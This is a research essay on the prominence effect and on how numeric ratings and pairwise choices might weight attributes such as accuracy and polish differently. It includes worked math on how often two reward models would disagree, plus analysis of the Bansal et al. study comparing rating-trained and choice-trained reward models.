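Montgomery, Gärling and colleagues (1990), in *Preference Judgments and Choice*, give an idea of how large the gap might be. They used eight problems, including a Swedish version of the road safety problem. They first had a pilot group do a matching task, and used the results to make the two options in each problem about equally good. Without a prominence effect, about half of people should then favour the option that is better on the more important attribute (the "prominent option").

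Of the 80 students in the main experiment, 39 chose between the options, 20 rated both from 0 to 100 on the same page, and 21 rated each on a separate page, with seven other pages in between. Averaged over seven problems, the prominent option came out ahead 70 percent of the time in choices, 60 percent in side-by-side ratings and 53 percent in separate ratings. For the road safety problem, the figures were 85, 83 and 58 percent, respectively. The 17-point average gap between choices and separate ratings was statistically reliable, but the 10-point gap between choices and side-by-side ratings fell just short of statistical reliability.

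Seeing the options together may therefore matter as much as choosing between them. A programme that leaves 750 people dead or injured looks much worse beside one that leaves 650 than it does alone. The students also scored how far each attribute value helped or hindered what they wanted, from −6 to 6. The two options' scores on the more important attribute differed by an average of 4.6 points among choosers and 4.4 among side-by-side raters, but by only 1.1 among separate raters.

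A later experiment found almost no gap between choices and ratings. Montgomery, Selart and colleagues (1994), in *The Judgment-Choice Discrepancy*, suspected that people who rate two options side by side first choose one in their heads. To discourage this, they put four options on each page: a matched pair and a variation on each. Half of the 72 students chose one option, and the other half rated all four. The prominent option came first in 65 percent of choices and 64 percent of ratings.

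These ratings were still made side by side, so the researchers had 24 more students rate only the matched options. Students rated the prominent option higher 79 percent of the time when they saw the options in pairs and 71 percent when they saw them one at a time. With 12 people in each group, this difference wasn't statistically reliable. In the main experiment, about 80 percent of the choices that went to one of the matched options went to the prominent one. That suggests a gap of about 9 points between choices and separate ratings, roughly half the gap in 1990, but the comparison is loose because the choosers saw four options.

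Separate ratings showed a prominence effect in 1994 and hardly any in 1990, and the reason is unclear. One possible reason is that everyone in the 1990 study also scored the individual attribute values, which may have drawn attention to the less important attribute. The students in the follow-up didn't do this. However, a third of the students in the main 1994 experiment did, and it made no reliable difference.

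Another third of the students thought aloud. In one problem, the more interesting of two books was too short for a train journey, and many students argued that they could read it slowly or read it twice. Choosers made an average of 5.9 such arguments, which played up the important attribute or played down the other, while raters made 3.1. Choosing seems to prompt people to argue for an option. But raters favoured the prominent option just as often while making fewer of these arguments, so the arguments can't fully explain the effect.

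Selart's three experiments with medical treatments had similar results. Half of the participants chose between two treatments, and the other half rated both from 0 to 100. Both groups generally favoured the more effective treatment. The only exception to this prominence effect was among choosers in the third experiment, when the treatments were similar and Selart had given the less effective one a bigger advantage in pain relief.

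The effect was generally larger when the treatments were far apart, for example when one scored 41 for effectiveness and 1 for pain relief and the other scored 1 and 78. Selart's explanation is that people stop making trade-offs in such cases and choose by effectiveness. But a constant weight could produce the same pattern. If effectiveness has 2.5 times the weight of pain relief, the more effective treatment's weighted total is higher by 2.5 points in the earlier pair and by 23 in this one, so people should choose it more often in this one. The share of people who favour an option therefore depends on the pair as well as the weights, and a fair comparison of choices with ratings has to use the same pairs for both.

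In *Preference Reversals in Judgment and Choice*, a dissertation that draws on several of these studies, Selart (1994) concludes that prominence in ratings counts against strategy compatibility, which implies that giving a numeric rating should encourage people to weigh both attributes. Fischer and Hawkins interpret their data as support for strategy compatibility because prominence was weaker in ratings than in choices. The Swedish experiments had overlapping authors and similar materials, so they are not fully independent evidence. Together, the results are consistent with anything from no gap between choices and ratings to a gap of 17 points.

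### Which attribute would be prominent for an annotator

None of these experiments involved AI responses, so what follows is inference. In the maple leaf example, accuracy is the most likely prominent attribute. Most annotators would probably call it more important than liveliness, and it is easier to defend because they can point to the sentence that is wrong. Response A leads by 3 points on accuracy and B by 5 on liveliness, so A wins whenever accuracy has more than five thirds of the weight of liveliness. If accuracy had twice the weight of liveliness in choices but only 1.5 times the weight in ratings, annotators would choose A but rate B higher. The prominence effect could therefore produce the reversal by itself, even if liveliness doesn't resemble a rating scale.

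Guesses about which attribute is prominent can be wrong. In one problem of their 1990 study, Montgomery and colleagues assumed that a hungry person choosing a restaurant would care more about portion size than taste. Only 15 percent of choosers picked the bigger portions. The researchers left the problem out of their main analysis and did not relabel taste as the important attribute after seeing the results. Anyone testing for prominence in AI labels would likewise need to find out what annotators consider most important before looking at their choices.

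The order of the criteria in the guidelines might influence which attribute a choice favours. The annotators in the study by Bansal and colleagues considered accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and someone who reads such a list may assume the first item matters most, even if the developers didn't intend that. If so, moving harmlessness to the top should change choices more than ratings.

Harmlessness can only affect a comparison when the responses differ in it, and two explanations of autumn leaves are about equally harmless. It matters more when a prompt asks about the safe dose of a medicine, and one response gives a careful answer while the other declines to help. An annotator may think that a worried parent needs the answer, but still find the refusal easy to defend because it can't hurt anyone. Her choice might then depend on whether she goes by what is most important or by what is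 easiest to justify. The prominent attribute probably varies from prompt to prompt, so a single set of weights for a whole dataset would average over very different cases.

Annotators also have to be able to judge accuracy for it to influence their choices. *Preference Construction under Prominence*, a dissertation on consumer choice, argues that people's use of the prominent attribute depends on how reliable its values seem. An annotator who knows nothing about leaf pigments may consider accuracy the most important attribute but, when comparing two confident explanations, have little to go on except the writing. Any extra weight on accuracy in choices should therefore be greatest when annotators can easily check the facts.

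Annotators who follow guidelines are applying someone else's priorities. Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002) studied a similar situation in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, in which 80 business students evaluated ski trips for an imaginary company. Bar charts showed how much the company valued each of five attributes, with 36 percent of the total weight on the most important one. The students rated single trips from 1 to 9, chose one trip from each set of three and did a matching task. They earned more if their answers reflected the company's values.

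The students gave the top attribute 7 percent less weight than the company did when choosing and 9 percent less when rating. In a second study with 60 students, the shortfalls were 9 and 21 percent. None was statistically reliable, but there was no sign of the excess weight in choices that the prominence effect predicts. Huber and colleagues point out that their students had more attributes to consider than participants in most prominence studies, and that the charts were always in view. Guidelines that spell out exact trade-offs might likewise reduce the prominence effect. If the guidelines only list criteria, annotators have to work out the trade-offs for themselves, as participants in the other experiments did.

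The students did overreact to bad values. Each attribute had three levels, and in the first study the company valued the step from worst to middle as much as the step from middle to best. The students treated the lower step as about 70 percent of the whole range in their choices and 59 percent in their ratings. The difference between choices and ratings was smaller in the second study, and not statistically reliable. A factual error is a bad value on accuracy, so annotators might punish it more heavily in choices than in ratings even if accuracy isn't prominent. But the same should be true of a very dull response, which would help B.

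### Asking for a written reason

Some developers ask annotators to explain their labels. If justifiability affects choices, this request should give more weight to attributes an annotator can point to, such as a factual error or an exceeded line limit, and less to charm. If only an attribute's importance matters, the request should make little difference. Simonson's results give some reason to expect an effect, though Selart's give some reason to expect it to be small.

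Even if having to justify a choice changes the attribute weights, the gap between ratings and pairwise labels need not widen. Raters who have to explain a score may also favour the attribute that is easiest to justify, which would move the weights in both formats in the same direction. In Selart's first experiment on justification, the prominence effect in choices was, if anything, slightly weaker among students who expected a class discussion.

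The effect may also depend on when an annotator learns that she has to explain her choice. If she learns this only after picking a response, she can look for a reason that fits her decision. After a few prompts she will expect the question, and may start to choose responses that are easy to explain. With the birthday poems, she might then pick the one that keeps to eight lines, even though she finds the other more charming and thinks charm matters more.

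## How different weights make two reward models disagree

If ratings and choices do weight attributes differently, the difference matters to a developer only when it changes which responses rank highest. An invented example shows how often that would happen. Suppose the responses to a prompt vary in two attributes, accuracy and polish (lively, fluent and well-organised writing). Both are measured in standard deviations, so a response with an accuracy of 1 is one standard deviation more accurate than average. For now, assume the two attributes are independent.

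Annotators who rate responses give the attributes equal weight, while annotators who choose between responses give accuracy four times the weight of polish. One reward model learns the first set of weights perfectly from ratings, and another learns the second set perfectly from pairwise labels:

$$r_R = 0.5\,z_1 + 0.5\,z_2, \qquad r_C = 0.8\,z_1 + 0.2\,z_2$$

Here $z_1$ is accuracy, $z_2$ is polish, $r_R$ is the rating model's reward and $r_C$ is the choice model's reward. The prominence effect predicts a gap in this direction if accuracy is the more important attribute. The size of the gap is made up, and is large so that its effects are easy to see.

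### How often the order changes

Suppose response A is one standard deviation more accurate than response B, and B is two standard deviations more polished than A. The rating model scores B higher, because B's lead in polish is worth 1.0 and A's lead in accuracy is worth only 0.5. The choice model scores A higher, because it values the same lead in accuracy at 0.8 and the lead in polish at 0.4. In general, the rating model scores B higher whenever B's lead in polish is bigger than A's lead in accuracy, but the choice model does so only when B's lead is more than four times as big. The models therefore disagree when the lead in polish is between one and four times the lead in accuracy.

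Two reward models that put different positive weights on the same two attributes can disagree only about pairs in which each response is better on one attribute. If response A is better on both, no positive weights can put response B ahead. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* (2018) uses this fact to study how rankings depend on weights. When each response is better on one attribute, their order switches at one particular ratio of the weights.

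If the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, we can calculate how many pairs the models disagree on. Each pair is a point on a graph, with the difference in accuracy on the horizontal axis and the difference in polish on the vertical axis. Because the attributes are independent and equally spread out, the cloud of points is round and every direction from its centre is equally likely. Conflicting pairs make up half the points and fill two opposite quadrants. Within each of those quadrants, the models disagree between the line where the two leads are equal, at 45 degrees, and the line where the lead in polish is four times the lead in accuracy, at 76 degrees. The models therefore disagree across 31 of the 90 degrees, which is about 34 percent of conflicting pairs and 17 percent of all pairs.

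The angle between the two sets of weights, drawn as arrows, is also 31 degrees. When the cloud is round, the probability that two linear rewards order a random pair differently is the angle between their weights divided by 180 degrees. *Covariance Structure and Coordinate Heterogeneity Govern Binary Quantization of Contrastive Embeddings* (2026) uses the same symmetry to calculate how often a random boundary separates two vectors. The rule also works with more than two attributes, because only the plane containing the two arrows matters.

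When the cloud isn't round, the correlation $\rho$ between the two models' scores takes the place of the angle:

$$P(\text{different order}) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi} = \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}$$

This is a version of Sheppard's formula, which *Exact Limits of Random Projections for Preserving Geometry* (2026) applies to the similar problem of how often compressing data changes which of two points is closer to a third. Even with a $\rho$ of 0.86, as in the accuracy and polish example, the models order about one pair in six differently.

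A developer can calculate $\rho$ without knowing the models' attribute weights, by having two trained reward models score the same responses. *STARC* (2023) describes ways to measure the difference between reward functions with the Pearson distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This distance runs from 0 for perfectly correlated scores to 1 for opposite ones, and is 0.27 in the example. But a low $\rho$ doesn't prove that the weights differ, because random errors in the labels or the training also reduce it. Unlike a difference in weights, such errors can reverse pairs in which one response is better on both attributes.

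### Correlated attributes hide the difference

Accuracy and polish probably aren't independent in practice. A system that has understood a question well is likely to write an answer that is both more accurate and better organised. If the two attributes have a correlation of 0.6, the correlation between the models' scores becomes

$$\rho = \frac{0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{0.8}\,\sqrt{0.872}} \approx 0.958$$

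and the models disagree about only 9 percent of pairs. The top of the fraction is the covariance of the two scores, and the bottom is the product of their standard deviations.

The annotators' weights are the same as before, but responses good on one attribute now tend to be good on the other, so only 30 percent of pairs conflict. The models still disagree on 31 percent of the conflicting pairs, only slightly less than the 34 percent when the attributes were independent. With a correlation of −0.6, they would disagree on 28 percent of all pairs. A negative correlation could arise if every response is close to the best the system can do within a word limit, so that more polish leaves less room for facts.

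A test set can therefore make two models look more alike than they would on pairs that are harder to judge. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on both formats, using the same prompts and responses, and tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks, each with a better and a worse response. Their best regression model, trained on helpfulness ratings, scored 93.0 percent. Their best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch on pairwise labels scored 92.7 percent. They conclude that the format doesn't matter much, as long as training makes full use of the information in the labels.

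This result is evidence against a large difference in overall quality, but it doesn't show how often the two models gave different answers. If their mistakes never overlapped, they could have disagreed on about 14 percent of tasks. In the example with independent attributes, suppose the correct weights are 0.64 for accuracy and 0.36 for polish, halfway between the two models by angle. Each model then orders 91.4 percent of pairs correctly. But one model's mistakes all favour polish and the other's all favour accuracy, so they never make the same mistake and disagree on about 17 percent of pairs.

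### Selecting the best of many responses

Developers use reward models to pick or train for unusually good responses, so random pairs understate the consequences. Best-of-n makes these easy to calculate. When the attributes follow a normal distribution, the best of $n$ responses has an expected reward of $M_n$ standard deviations above average, where $M_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves this for linear rewards. With independent attributes, the expected accuracy and polish of the winner are

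$$\mathbb{E}[z_{\text{best}}] = M_n \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $w$ is the pair of weights and $\lVert w \rVert$ is its length. For 64 responses, $M_n$ is about 2.344. The rating model's weights divided by their length are 0.707 and 0.707, so its winner gains 1.66 on each attribute. For the choice model they are 0.970 and 0.243, so its winner gains 2.27 on accuracy and 0.57 on polish.

| Responses sampled | Rating model: accuracy | Rating model: polish | Choice model: accuracy | Choice model: polish |
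|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.27 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.14 | 0.79 |

The gap in polish grows from about a quarter of a standard deviation with two responses to more than one standard deviation with 64. It keeps growing, but slowly, because $M_n$ is never more than $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. Both models pick responses that are above average on both attributes, so a developer who had trained only one of them might see nothing wrong.

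The rating model's winner from 64 responses scores 1.66 under the choice model's weights, and the choice model's own winner scores 1.93. The first score is 86 percent of the second, and this ratio is the same for any number of responses. In this example, selecting from more responses makes the two systems less alike but never makes the rating model's winner worse under the choice model's weights.

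This reassuring result depends on the attributes having no upper limit. Real scores may also not follow a normal distribution. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares the scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts with a normal distribution and finds systematic departures, particularly among the highest and lowest scores. Best-of-n depends on the highest scores, so the table is only a rough guide to results with real responses.

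When attributes compete, more optimisation can do harm. Suppose that accuracy can't exceed 3, polish can't exceed 4, and the best possible trade-offs lie on a straight line from a response with accuracy 3 and polish 1 to one with accuracy 1 and polish 4. Training with the rating model starts from an average response and raises both attributes equally until it reaches the line, where both are 2.2. After that, training can increase the rating model's reward only by moving along the line towards accuracy 1 and polish 4. Moving all the way there raises the rating model's reward from 2.2 to 2.5 but lowers the choice model's reward from 2.2 to 1.6.

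Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain such reversals similarly in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. Karwowski and colleagues measure the distance between two rewards by the angle between them, after a projection that removes differences with no effect on behaviour. If the angle is zero, the rewards rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. When they optimised one reward in small simulated environments such as grid worlds, a second reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments.

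A fall like this isn't specific to rating formats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) finds that under best-of-n, the score from a "gold" reward model, which stands in for the true reward, follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the system from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls after that. The system there was optimising an imperfect copy of the gold model, so a fall can happen without any difference between ratings and choices.

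### Training one model on both formats

A developer with both kinds of labels may want to pool them. In the simplest version of pooling, every label measures the difference between two responses on a common scale, and the developer fits one linear model by minimising squared error. If a share $q$ of the labels comes from ratings, and both formats cover similar pairs, the pooled weights are

$$w_{\text{pooled}} = q\,w_R + (1-q)\,w_C$$

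A model trained on equal amounts of numeric ratings and pairwise labels learns a weight of 0.65 for accuracy and 0.35 for polish. When the attributes are independent, it disagrees with the rating model on about 9 percent of pairs and with the choice model on about 8 percent. These add up to the original 17 percent, so pooling splits the disagreement between the two formats but doesn't reduce the total.

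The blend depends on the ratio of pairwise labels to ratings. With four pairwise labels for every rating, the weights become 0.74 and 0.26. A developer who buys more pairwise labels just to reduce noise would also get a model that gives less weight to polish, even though the annotators' preferences have not changed. With the regression and Bradley–Terry losses that developers use, the blend also depends on how strongly each loss affects training, so doubling the weight on one loss acts like doubling the number of corresponding labels.

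Developers can also train on one format after the other. Wang and colleagues initialized a Bradley–Terry model from their regression model and trained it on pairwise labels, which raised the RewardBench score to 93.7 percent. They suggest that the two kinds of labels contain complementary information. In the linear example, training on pairwise labels for long enough would erase the rating weights, and stopping early would leave a blend of the rating and pairwise weights.

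Wang and colleagues then extrapolated, moving the model's parameters further in the direction from the regression model to the Bradley–Terry model. This raised the score again, to 94.1 percent. If the two models differed partly in their attribute weights, extrapolation may have exaggerated that difference. The benchmark shows no sign of harm, but its overall score doesn't show which attributes gained weight.

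A third approach is to train separate models and average their rewards, which again gives 0.65 and 0.35 in the example. Metz and colleagues averaged reward models from six types of simulated feedback. The average matched the best single type in one simulated walking task, but did no better than a typical single type in another. All six types came from the same underlying rewards, so these results don't show what happens when the weights differ. Metz and colleagues also tried giving more influence to models with more certain predictions. If formats differ in their weights, this would favour the format with more consistent labels, even if its weights are wrong.

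### One reward or two

The theoretical case for pooling comes from reward-rational choice, the framework in which Jeon and colleagues treat all feedback as evidence about a single reward. Their examples don't include seven-point ratings. The closest is reward and punishment, in which praise means the person prefers what the robot did to what they expected, and punishment means the opposite. One could extend this to ratings by treating a 5 as a preference for the response over a typical 4 but not over a typical 6.

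The framework multiplies the probabilities of different types of feedback, which assumes that all the feedback depends on the same reward and that the pieces of feedback are independent given that reward. If ratings and choices have different weights, the assumption of a single reward fails, even if independence holds. For example, an annotator's errors in rating may be unrelated to her errors in choosing, but no single reward can fit both types of feedback because her ratings follow $r_R$ and her choices follow $r_C$.

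Fitting a separate noise level for each format doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it leaves the ratio of the attribute weights unchanged. Ghosal and colleagues found a similar limit when they simulated people with systematic biases, such as too much focus on immediate rewards. When the simulated people demonstrated a task, fitting the noise level often gave much worse results than knowing the exact bias. Fitting it hardly helped when they were too optimistic or pessimistic. This is only an analogy, because the biases were in planning and not in attribute weights.

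The framework could fit both formats if a choice stood for something other than the actual responses. Suppose that choosing makes accuracy seem 1.6 times as large as it is, and polish 0.4 times. A single reward with equal weights would then explain both the ratings and the choices. A reward with weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on polish would also explain both, if rating makes accuracy seem 0.625 times as large as it is and polish 2.5 times. Both accounts fit the labels equally well, so we can't tell from the labels which weights are the annotator's real ones, or whether she has any that don't depend on the task.

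Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong model of the person can do more harm than good, and could even produce a worse reward than one a designer writes by hand. Letting the system choose which kind of feedback to request, as they propose, adds another risk. It would choose the format with the higher expected information, which Ghosal and colleagues show depends strongly on the noise levels. Over time, the noise in each format could determine how much weight the learned reward gives to polish.

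### Why more labels of one kind don't help

Research on the choice between formats often treats the problem as one of noise. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, assume that every item has one true quality, and that scores and comparisons are noisy measurements of it. In their model, $n$ scores spread evenly over $d$ items give an average squared error of

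$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

per item, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Doubling the number of scores therefore halves the error.

Their own experiments give some reason to doubt that people compare items by scoring each one and then comparing the scores. In seven tasks with 100 participants each, direct comparisons contained fewer errors than scores that the researchers had converted into comparisons. When people judged the areas of circles, for example, the error rate was 6 percent for direct comparisons and 18 percent for converted scores. Five of the tasks had a single correct quantity, so they involved no trade-off between attributes. In another, people judged advertising taglines for originality, clarity and relevance. The researchers measured how much people using the same format disagreed with one another, which wouldn't reveal a change in weights that affected everyone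 equally.

Sun and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons, a Bradley–Terry model learns the true reward up to a constant. Their proof assumes that each response has a fixed true value. If attributes have different weights in choices and ratings, even a large number of choices can reveal at most the reward behind the choices. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* illustrates how extra comparisons help when there is only one reward to find. The best gain in a gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which ranged from 600 to 300,000.

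Suppose a developer wants a model with the choice weights but has only ratings. With few ratings at first, random errors reduce the correlation between the model's scores and those of a perfect rating model to 0.9. If the errors are unrelated to the attributes, the correlation with the choice model is 0.9 × 0.857, about 0.77, and the two models disagree about 22 percent of pairs. Collecting more ratings removes the errors and lowers the disagreement to 17 percent, but no further. The developer could not detect the remaining gap from the ratings alone, since a model with equal weights would predict new ratings accurately.

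## A study that followed both formats from labels to trained models

To find out whether ratings and choices weight attributes differently, a developer needs both kinds of label for the same responses. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues collected both, trained a reward model on each, and had people and an AI judge evaluate the results in both formats. The responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, and the AI judge was GPT-3.5-Turbo. Both models are now old, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer ones, but among early studies this one comes closest to testing the hypothesis.

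Alpaca-7B wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions, which ranged from everyday questions to intricate language exercises. GPT-3.5 gave 24,600 ratings from 1 to 7 and compared 46,500 pairs of responses. For 500 of the same pairs, four Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated each of the 1,000 responses, and four chose between the responses in each pair or called a tie.

Thirteen people did the rating and another 13 did the choosing. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly cites the study as showing that the formats disagree even when the same annotators use both. If the raters favour A and the choosers favour B, the two groups may simply have different tastes. With so few people per format, two or three who followed the instructions unusually strictly could tilt a whole group's results.

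### What the 60 percent is made of

Bansal and colleagues report in their abstract that ratings and choices disagree about 60 percent of the time, for both people and AI. To compare the formats, they treated the higher-rated response as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. Each format then had three possible results for each pair (the first response, the second or a tie), and any mismatch counted as a disagreement.

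| Ratings compared with choices | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same response wins in both | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite responses win | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The first two rows add up to 40.6 percent agreement for people and 42 percent for GPT-3.5. (The paper's introduction swaps the two disagreement figures.) This agreement is poor, because given how often each verdict occurred, two unrelated sets of verdicts would have matched on about 33 percent of people's pairs and 38 percent of GPT-3.5's.

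But about three quarters of the disagreements between the formats for people, and 85 percent for GPT-3.5, were pairs tied in one format but not the other. Only the last row of the table contains reversals. Among pairs with no tie in either format, the reversal rate is 34 percent for people and 38 percent for GPT-3.5, compared with about 50 percent if the verdicts were unrelated.

We can learn little about attribute weights from a tie in one format. People tied 41 percent of pairs when rating but only 31 percent when choosing. Ratings often tied because people gave so many perfect 7s, while choosers may have had a reason to avoid ties. On the form that Bansal and colleagues used when they also asked for explanations, the tie option included the instruction "Use Sparingly".

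Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about every pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and recorded a tie whenever its pick changed. This happened for 47 percent of pairs. They describe it as hedging, but a judge that always picked whichever response came first would get a tie on every pair, however firm each of its answers was. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that swapping the order also changed the preferences of the newer models it tested, on roughly 24 to 45 percent of pairs, in a task about the relevance of search results.

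Even the reversals could come from noise. Suppose that one response in each pair is better, and that each format identifies it with probability $p$, making its mistakes independently of the other format. The formats then pick opposite responses with probability

$$P(\text{reversal}) = 2p(1-p)$$

which is 34 percent when $p$ is about 0.78. Two formats with identical attribute weights would therefore produce the reversal rate seen in people if each got about 22 percent of the decided pairs wrong. For GPT-3.5 the figure is about 26 percent.

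To check whether the format caused the disagreement, we can look at how often people disagree when they use the same format. Choosers agreed with one another 62.7 percent of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. By the same measure, the table shows about 63 percent agreement between people's ratings and choices. This comparison is rough because the result depends on how we combine the four judgments of each pair. Still, choosers seem to have agreed with raters about as much as with each other, so the 60 percent headline figure is weak evidence that the format changed anything.

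Reversals were also more common when the two ratings were close. When both formats picked the same response, people's ratings of the two responses differed by 1.58 points on average, compared with 1.28 points in reversals. For GPT-3.5, the gaps were 1.22 and 1.12. GPT-3.5 rated in whole points, so every reversal had a gap of at least 1 point, and the average of 1.12 means that at least 88 percent of its reversals had a gap of exactly 1 point.

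Bansal and colleagues suggest that when two responses are about equally good, annotators fall back on the qualities they care about. That may be true, but noise would produce the same pattern, because a small error can reverse the order of two responses only if they are close in quality. A difference in attribute weights would also produce it, because it mostly changes the order when the two responses' advantages roughly cancel out.

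### Which attributes each format favoured

Bansal and colleagues also claim in the abstract that people rated denser responses higher but preferred accuracy when choosing between responses, which would fit the maple leaf example. In the abstract published by the machine learning conference ICLR, they limit this claim to one comparison. Yet the example they discuss in most detail points to the opposite pattern.

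This example comes from a follow-up with 50 instructions and two responses to each. Three people rated each response, three others chose between the two, and everyone wrote a line or two of explanation. The instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used the word "peeling", mentioned PersonX and PersonY only once each, and had PersonX as the answer. Neither response contains a blank. The first asks which of the two people is better at peeling oranges and adds a note that X is the expert. The second is a story of about 60 words in which PersonY asks for a sip of orange juice, is refused, and eventually gets one. It then asks who is peeling the orange and gives the answer.

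The raters gave the first response 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2. The rater who gave the 1 said the response broke three rules: it used the names too often, its answer could be either person, and its question was too long. But two of the three people who chose between the responses preferred the second. One thought it made more sense, and the other liked that it "manages to make a riddle out of it" and found the first "kind of boring in comparison". The third picked the first response because the second answers its own question.

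Raters favoured the response that broke fewer rules, while most choosers favoured the denser and livelier one. Bansal and colleagues describe the example the same way in the body of the paper. If it reflects a real difference in weights, it supports the guess that instructions suit a numeric scale because people can count them. It fits poorly with the prominence effect, at least if following instructions is the most important attribute here and the easiest to defend.

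In a similar example, someone asks what *Age of Empires* is and supplies a long paragraph about the video game series. The first response summarises the paragraph and the second copies it almost word for word. Both stop mid-sentence. All three choosers preferred the copy, which they found more complete or more detailed. But the raters gave the summary an average of 5 and the copy 4, and one complained that the copy just repeated the input.

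A third example is closer to the paper's abstract. The instruction asked for a question about how often an event happens, without giving away the answer in the text. Two of the three choosers preferred the first response, one of them because it followed all the instructions while the second mentioned the answer. The three raters scored the second response slightly higher, 20 to 18 in total, and mostly gave generic comments, such as that it met the requirements. The choosers seem to have paid more attention to the rules here, but the margins are small, and a single chooser could have swung the vote.

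Why can't such examples settle the weights? Take the orange-peeling pair and suppose that the first response leads by $a$ on following instructions, while the second leads by $b$ on liveliness. If $w_1$ is the weight of instructions and $w_2$ that of liveliness, the two verdicts imply

$$\left(\frac{w_1}{w_2}\right)_{\text{choice}} < \frac{b}{a} < \left(\frac{w_1}{w_2}\right)_{\text{rating}}$$

Different people gave the two verdicts, and nobody measured $a$ or $b$, so the verdicts don't show that anyone's weights shifted. They would if one person had given both without error and only these two attributes mattered. The first inequality would also have disappeared if one chooser had decided differently. Bansal and colleagues picked these examples because the two formats gave conflicting results, so we can't use them to judge which kind of reversal is more common across the 500 pairs.

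The annotators' explanations are also weaker evidence than they look. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants failed to detect 91 percent of these swaps. One had chosen a response that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. Shown the other response, which says that Lucifer is itself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. People can sincerely defend choices they never made, so an annotator's remark that a response was boring doesn't establish that boredom decided the choice.

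Estimating attribute weights would require scoring many pairs on attributes such as accuracy and liveliness, then running a separate regression for each format. Someone could still do this with the original labels, which are public on Hugging Face as the *sparse feedback* dataset.

### No sign of a preference for length

Bansal and colleagues measured one attribute, response length, across a large sample, and it made almost no difference to people's ratings or choices. Responses that people rated 2 averaged 45 words and those they rated 7 averaged 48, with no steady rise in between. In the pairwise comparisons, the chosen and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words.

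The number of different words in a response, a crude measure of density, varied just as little. It averaged 36 or 37 at every human rating from 3 to 7, and 38 for both the chosen and rejected responses in the pairwise comparisons. By this measure, at least, raters showed no general tendency to reward density.

The responses GPT-3.5 rated 2 averaged 32 words, while those it rated 5 or higher averaged 47 to 49. In pairwise choices, however, the responses it preferred were slightly shorter than those it rejected, averaging 49.0 words compared with 50.2. This difference would be consistent with length counting for more in ratings than in choices, but the effect appears only at the bottom of the rating scale, where short responses may have scored low because they were incomplete.

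The result for people contrasts with the analysis by Chen and colleagues, in which length was the feature most strongly associated with ratings. The contrast may not mean much, because Alpaca-7B's responses were limited to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left little room for length to vary. The rating averages also combine all the instructions, while Chen and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt. If extra length helps answers to open questions but hurts exercises with a word limit, the two effects could cancel out in an overall average.

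### Best-of-64 under each evaluation format

Bansal and colleagues had too few human labels to train on, so they trained their reward models only on labels from GPT-3.5. They trained one version of Alpaca-7B, the rating model, on the ratings by regression, and another, the choice model, on the choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. They then used each model to select the best of 64 responses from the original Alpaca-7B to each of 553 new instructions.

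Evaluators compared every selected response with one from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. In the choice evaluation, they saw both responses and picked the better one. In the rating evaluation, they scored each response separately, and the higher score won. The win rate was the average over all instructions, counting a win as one point and a tie as half a point.

When people evaluated by choosing between two responses, a random response from Alpaca-7B had a win rate of 33.9 percent. Using the rating model to select responses raised this by 5.3 points to 39.2 percent, and using the choice model raised it by 11.2 points to 45.1 percent. When people evaluated by rating, the gains were 5.0 points for the rating model and 4.3 for the choice model. A developer who ran only the choice evaluation would therefore conclude that pairwise labels are clearly better, but would see no reason to prefer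 either format after running only the rating evaluation.

The choice model led by 5.9 points in one evaluation and trailed by 0.7 in the other. That is an average lead of 2.6 points for the choice model, plus a shift of 3.3 points in each evaluation towards the model trained in that evaluation's format. Different attribute weights would produce the shift, because each model's winners do best under the weights that selected them. Different weights alone wouldn't predict the average lead, which might be because GPT-3.5's choices were less noisy than its ratings.

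Ties explain a little of the change, because they pull every win rate towards 50 percent and ratings produce more of them. With the tie rates from the 500 labelled pairs, a lead of 5.9 points in choices would shrink to about 5.1 in ratings. Chance is a more serious concern. If each win rate comes from 553 independent verdicts, the margin of error for the difference between two of them is about 6 points, so even the lead in the choice evaluation is borderline.

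Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment in several ways, using GPT-3.5 as the evaluator. In one they replaced the reward models with RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model. In another they kept the Alpaca reward models but fine-tuned the chatbot on the responses each one selected for 5,000 instructions. They then evaluated a single response from each fine-tuned chatbot. The last row of the table is a control in which the rating model learned from ratings converted into choices.

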